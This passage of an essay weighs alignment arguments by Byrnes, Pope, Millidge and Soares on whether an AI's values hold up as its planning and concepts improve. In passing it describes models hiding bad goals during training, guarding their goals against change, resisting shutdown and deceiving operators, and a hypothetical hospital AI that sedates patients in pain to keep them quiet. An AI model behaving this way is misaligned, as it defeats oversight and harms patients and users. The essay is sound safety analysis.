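Byrnes replies that Pope considers how quickly people pass on ideas but leaves out selection and accumulation. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet people developed science without anyone outside the species giving them better brains or data. Humans are still changing, so Ev would be even more surprised if she came back in another 100,000 years. As for separate training runs, adults keep learning throughout their lives, and Byrnes expects the most important AI systems to do so too.

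If an AI keeps learning, however, the line between training and use becomes less clear, and its values may keep changing too. This could help if people keep giving good feedback, but it could do harm if the only feedback is whether the AI's plans succeed, because that rewards skill without correcting the goal.

Pope expects alignment methods to keep working after jumps in capability. He lists eight of these methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent technical advances, and doubts that any of the advances would ruin any of the methods. Most of the advances make training more efficient or more stable, though, and a larger change might do more damage. Pope makes an exception for methods that depend on a network's internal structure. These include probes and dictionaries of features, the main tools for finding out whether a model's concepts have changed.

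Pope and Byrnes are closer than they first appear. Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. Systems gathering their own data would be running something close to Byrnes's loop, and Pope considers this the more dangerous of the two. He argues that a model gets its values mostly from its data, so a system that trains on its own output could drift in ways that are hard to predict.

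### Is it easier to judge than to act?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge reverses Soares's claim, arguing that it is usually easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. Mathematicians can check a proof far more easily than they can find one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. A reward model is often just a small addition to a large language model, yet it works reasonably well. When judging outcomes, an agent can also be cautious and treat any it is unsure about as bad, but an agent that has to act in an uncertain world can't simply assume the worst.

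To show the appeal of this view, Byrnes gives the example of a person who has no idea how to make a super-plague but is still firmly against making one. If an AI's values are like this, they will already cover outcomes it can't yet bring about, and a planning jump will do much less harm.

Millidge concedes that a model might find errors in its reward model if it optimises directly against it and is much more powerful. This is over-optimisation, which the best-of-n experiments show happening with ordinary reward models. A strong planner picks out the cases in which the judge is wrong, even if judging is easier than acting on average. Caution helps only when the judge's estimates reflect its uncertainty. KataGo, for example, gave itself a high chance of winning until shortly before it lost its ring of stones.

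New concepts raise a different problem because they can make it unclear what an old value applies to. Plague is still recognizable under a better theory of disease, so it remains easy to oppose. Doctors had a harder time with ventilated patients whose brains had stopped working, because getting better at judging outcomes could not settle what "alive" meant.

Millidge has a good reply to part of this. People write a lot about what they value, so a model that learns to predict text also learns a detailed account of human values, and that account improves as the model does. One commenter on Byrnes's post contrasts this with the few crude drives that Ev gave her humans. But people now understand genetic fitness well too, and still don't pursue it. Byrnes asks whether the AI is robustly motivated to be obedient, or only in a way that won't survive many rounds of new ideas and options.

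### An AI that preserves its own goals

The DeepMind researchers also examined a plan in which developers would find a model with good goals before the jump and rely on it to protect those goals. An agent usually has a reason to protect its goals, since a future version of itself with different goals would serve its present ones badly. If the model foresaw that a new way of thinking would corrupt its goals, it might choose not to think that way.

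The model needs good goals before it understands that it is in training, because a model that already understands this could learn to hide bad goals. It also has to be able to think about its goals before its other abilities improve rapidly. The researchers consider this second condition fairly likely, since predicting how one's goals might change is easier than achieving them. They are somewhat encouraged that human values survived the development of language, but they note that those values may have survived because they stayed useful, without anyone deliberately protecting them.

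A planning jump leaves V unchanged, so the model has little to preserve. One critic of the plan objected that an AI that keeps its old goals would stop doing what people want, because what people wanted was never the best way to achieve those goals. The maintenance robot that favours a silent alarm would protect that preference from change.

Another reply emphasised concepts, arguing that an AI can have only a proxy for human flourishing as its goal until it understands what a human is and what it means to flourish. On this view, safety depends on how the goal generalises as the AI's understanding grows. An AI that trades to make money could turn out safe if it noticed that money had only ever been a means for people to get what they want. But it would also have to care about that discovery, and the example of genetic fitness shows that an agent can learn what its goal was for without adopting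 that purpose.

For a planning jump, the plan works only if the model's goal was right to begin with. A conceptual jump requires the model to translate its goal into new terms, which it can't do by simply refusing to change. The researchers hope that a model that truly wants to help would ask people how to apply its goals when its concepts change.

### Four combinations

Suppose a hospital trains an AI to keep patients comfortable. In training, patients in pain always complained and the others stayed quiet, so the system learned a single category, "comfortable", that doesn't distinguish patients who are free of pain from those who are merely quiet. The table shows what might happen under each combination of changes.

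| | Planning about as before | Planning much stronger |
|---|---|---|
| **Concepts unchanged** | It treats patients much as it did in testing. | It finds new ways to make patients quiet, including some that leave them in pain. |
| **Concepts changed** | It can tell quiet patients from pain-free ones, and its value may attach to either. | It pursues whichever of the two its value has attached to, and does so far more effectively. |

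Soares's conclusion requires much stronger planning, but not new concepts. His examples of systems that resist shutdown or deceive their operators depend on long-range planning and would work just as well if the AI's concepts had stayed the same. New concepts might help an AI carry out such plans, but the argument doesn't depend on them changing what the AI's values mean.

New concepts may also prevent some of the harm that better planning would cause. A system that can't tell whether a silent person is free of pain will eventually sedate somebody who is suffering, if it searches hard enough. Once it can tell the difference, it at least has a chance of pursuing the right goal. A developer who treats every gain in capability as the same kind of threat might hold back an improvement in understanding that would make later improvements in planning safer.

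Soares therefore makes no logical mistake in leaving the kind of jump unspecified, since the argument holds together on the planning reading alone. People do make a mistake when they use evidence for one reading to defend or attack the other. Contraception shows how more options can change what an unchanged desire leads to, so it is poor evidence that new concepts will leave values without meaning. Similarly, natural abstractions would make ontological crises rarer, but they would not stop a strong planner from exploiting a proxy.

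Treating the two kinds of jump as one does no harm in a general warning that a system may behave differently once it is much more capable. It is more of a problem for a developer who has to decide what to do, because the two call for different measures. Limiting search and doing trial runs with extra search address planning, while probing for new distinctions and asking people about ambiguous cases address concepts.

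Byrnes makes the stronger claim that the two jumps will arrive together because a single loop produces both. In a reply to a comment on the post, Byrnes accepts that the problem would disappear if AI systems always had about the same ontologies and powers as their human supervisors and were continually corrected. This condition covers both kinds of gain, though Byrnes doubts it will be met.

AlphaZero supports the idea that new concepts and better planning arrive together, because its search and its evaluation improved each other throughout training. Language models offer weaker support, since OpenAI's gains from reasoning training came well before the recent improvement in its base models. While people still decide when each kind of training happens, they can give a model new concepts, check what its values now apply to, and only then let it plan further ahead. An AI that ran this training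 cycle by itself would not pause for that check unless its developers built in a pause.
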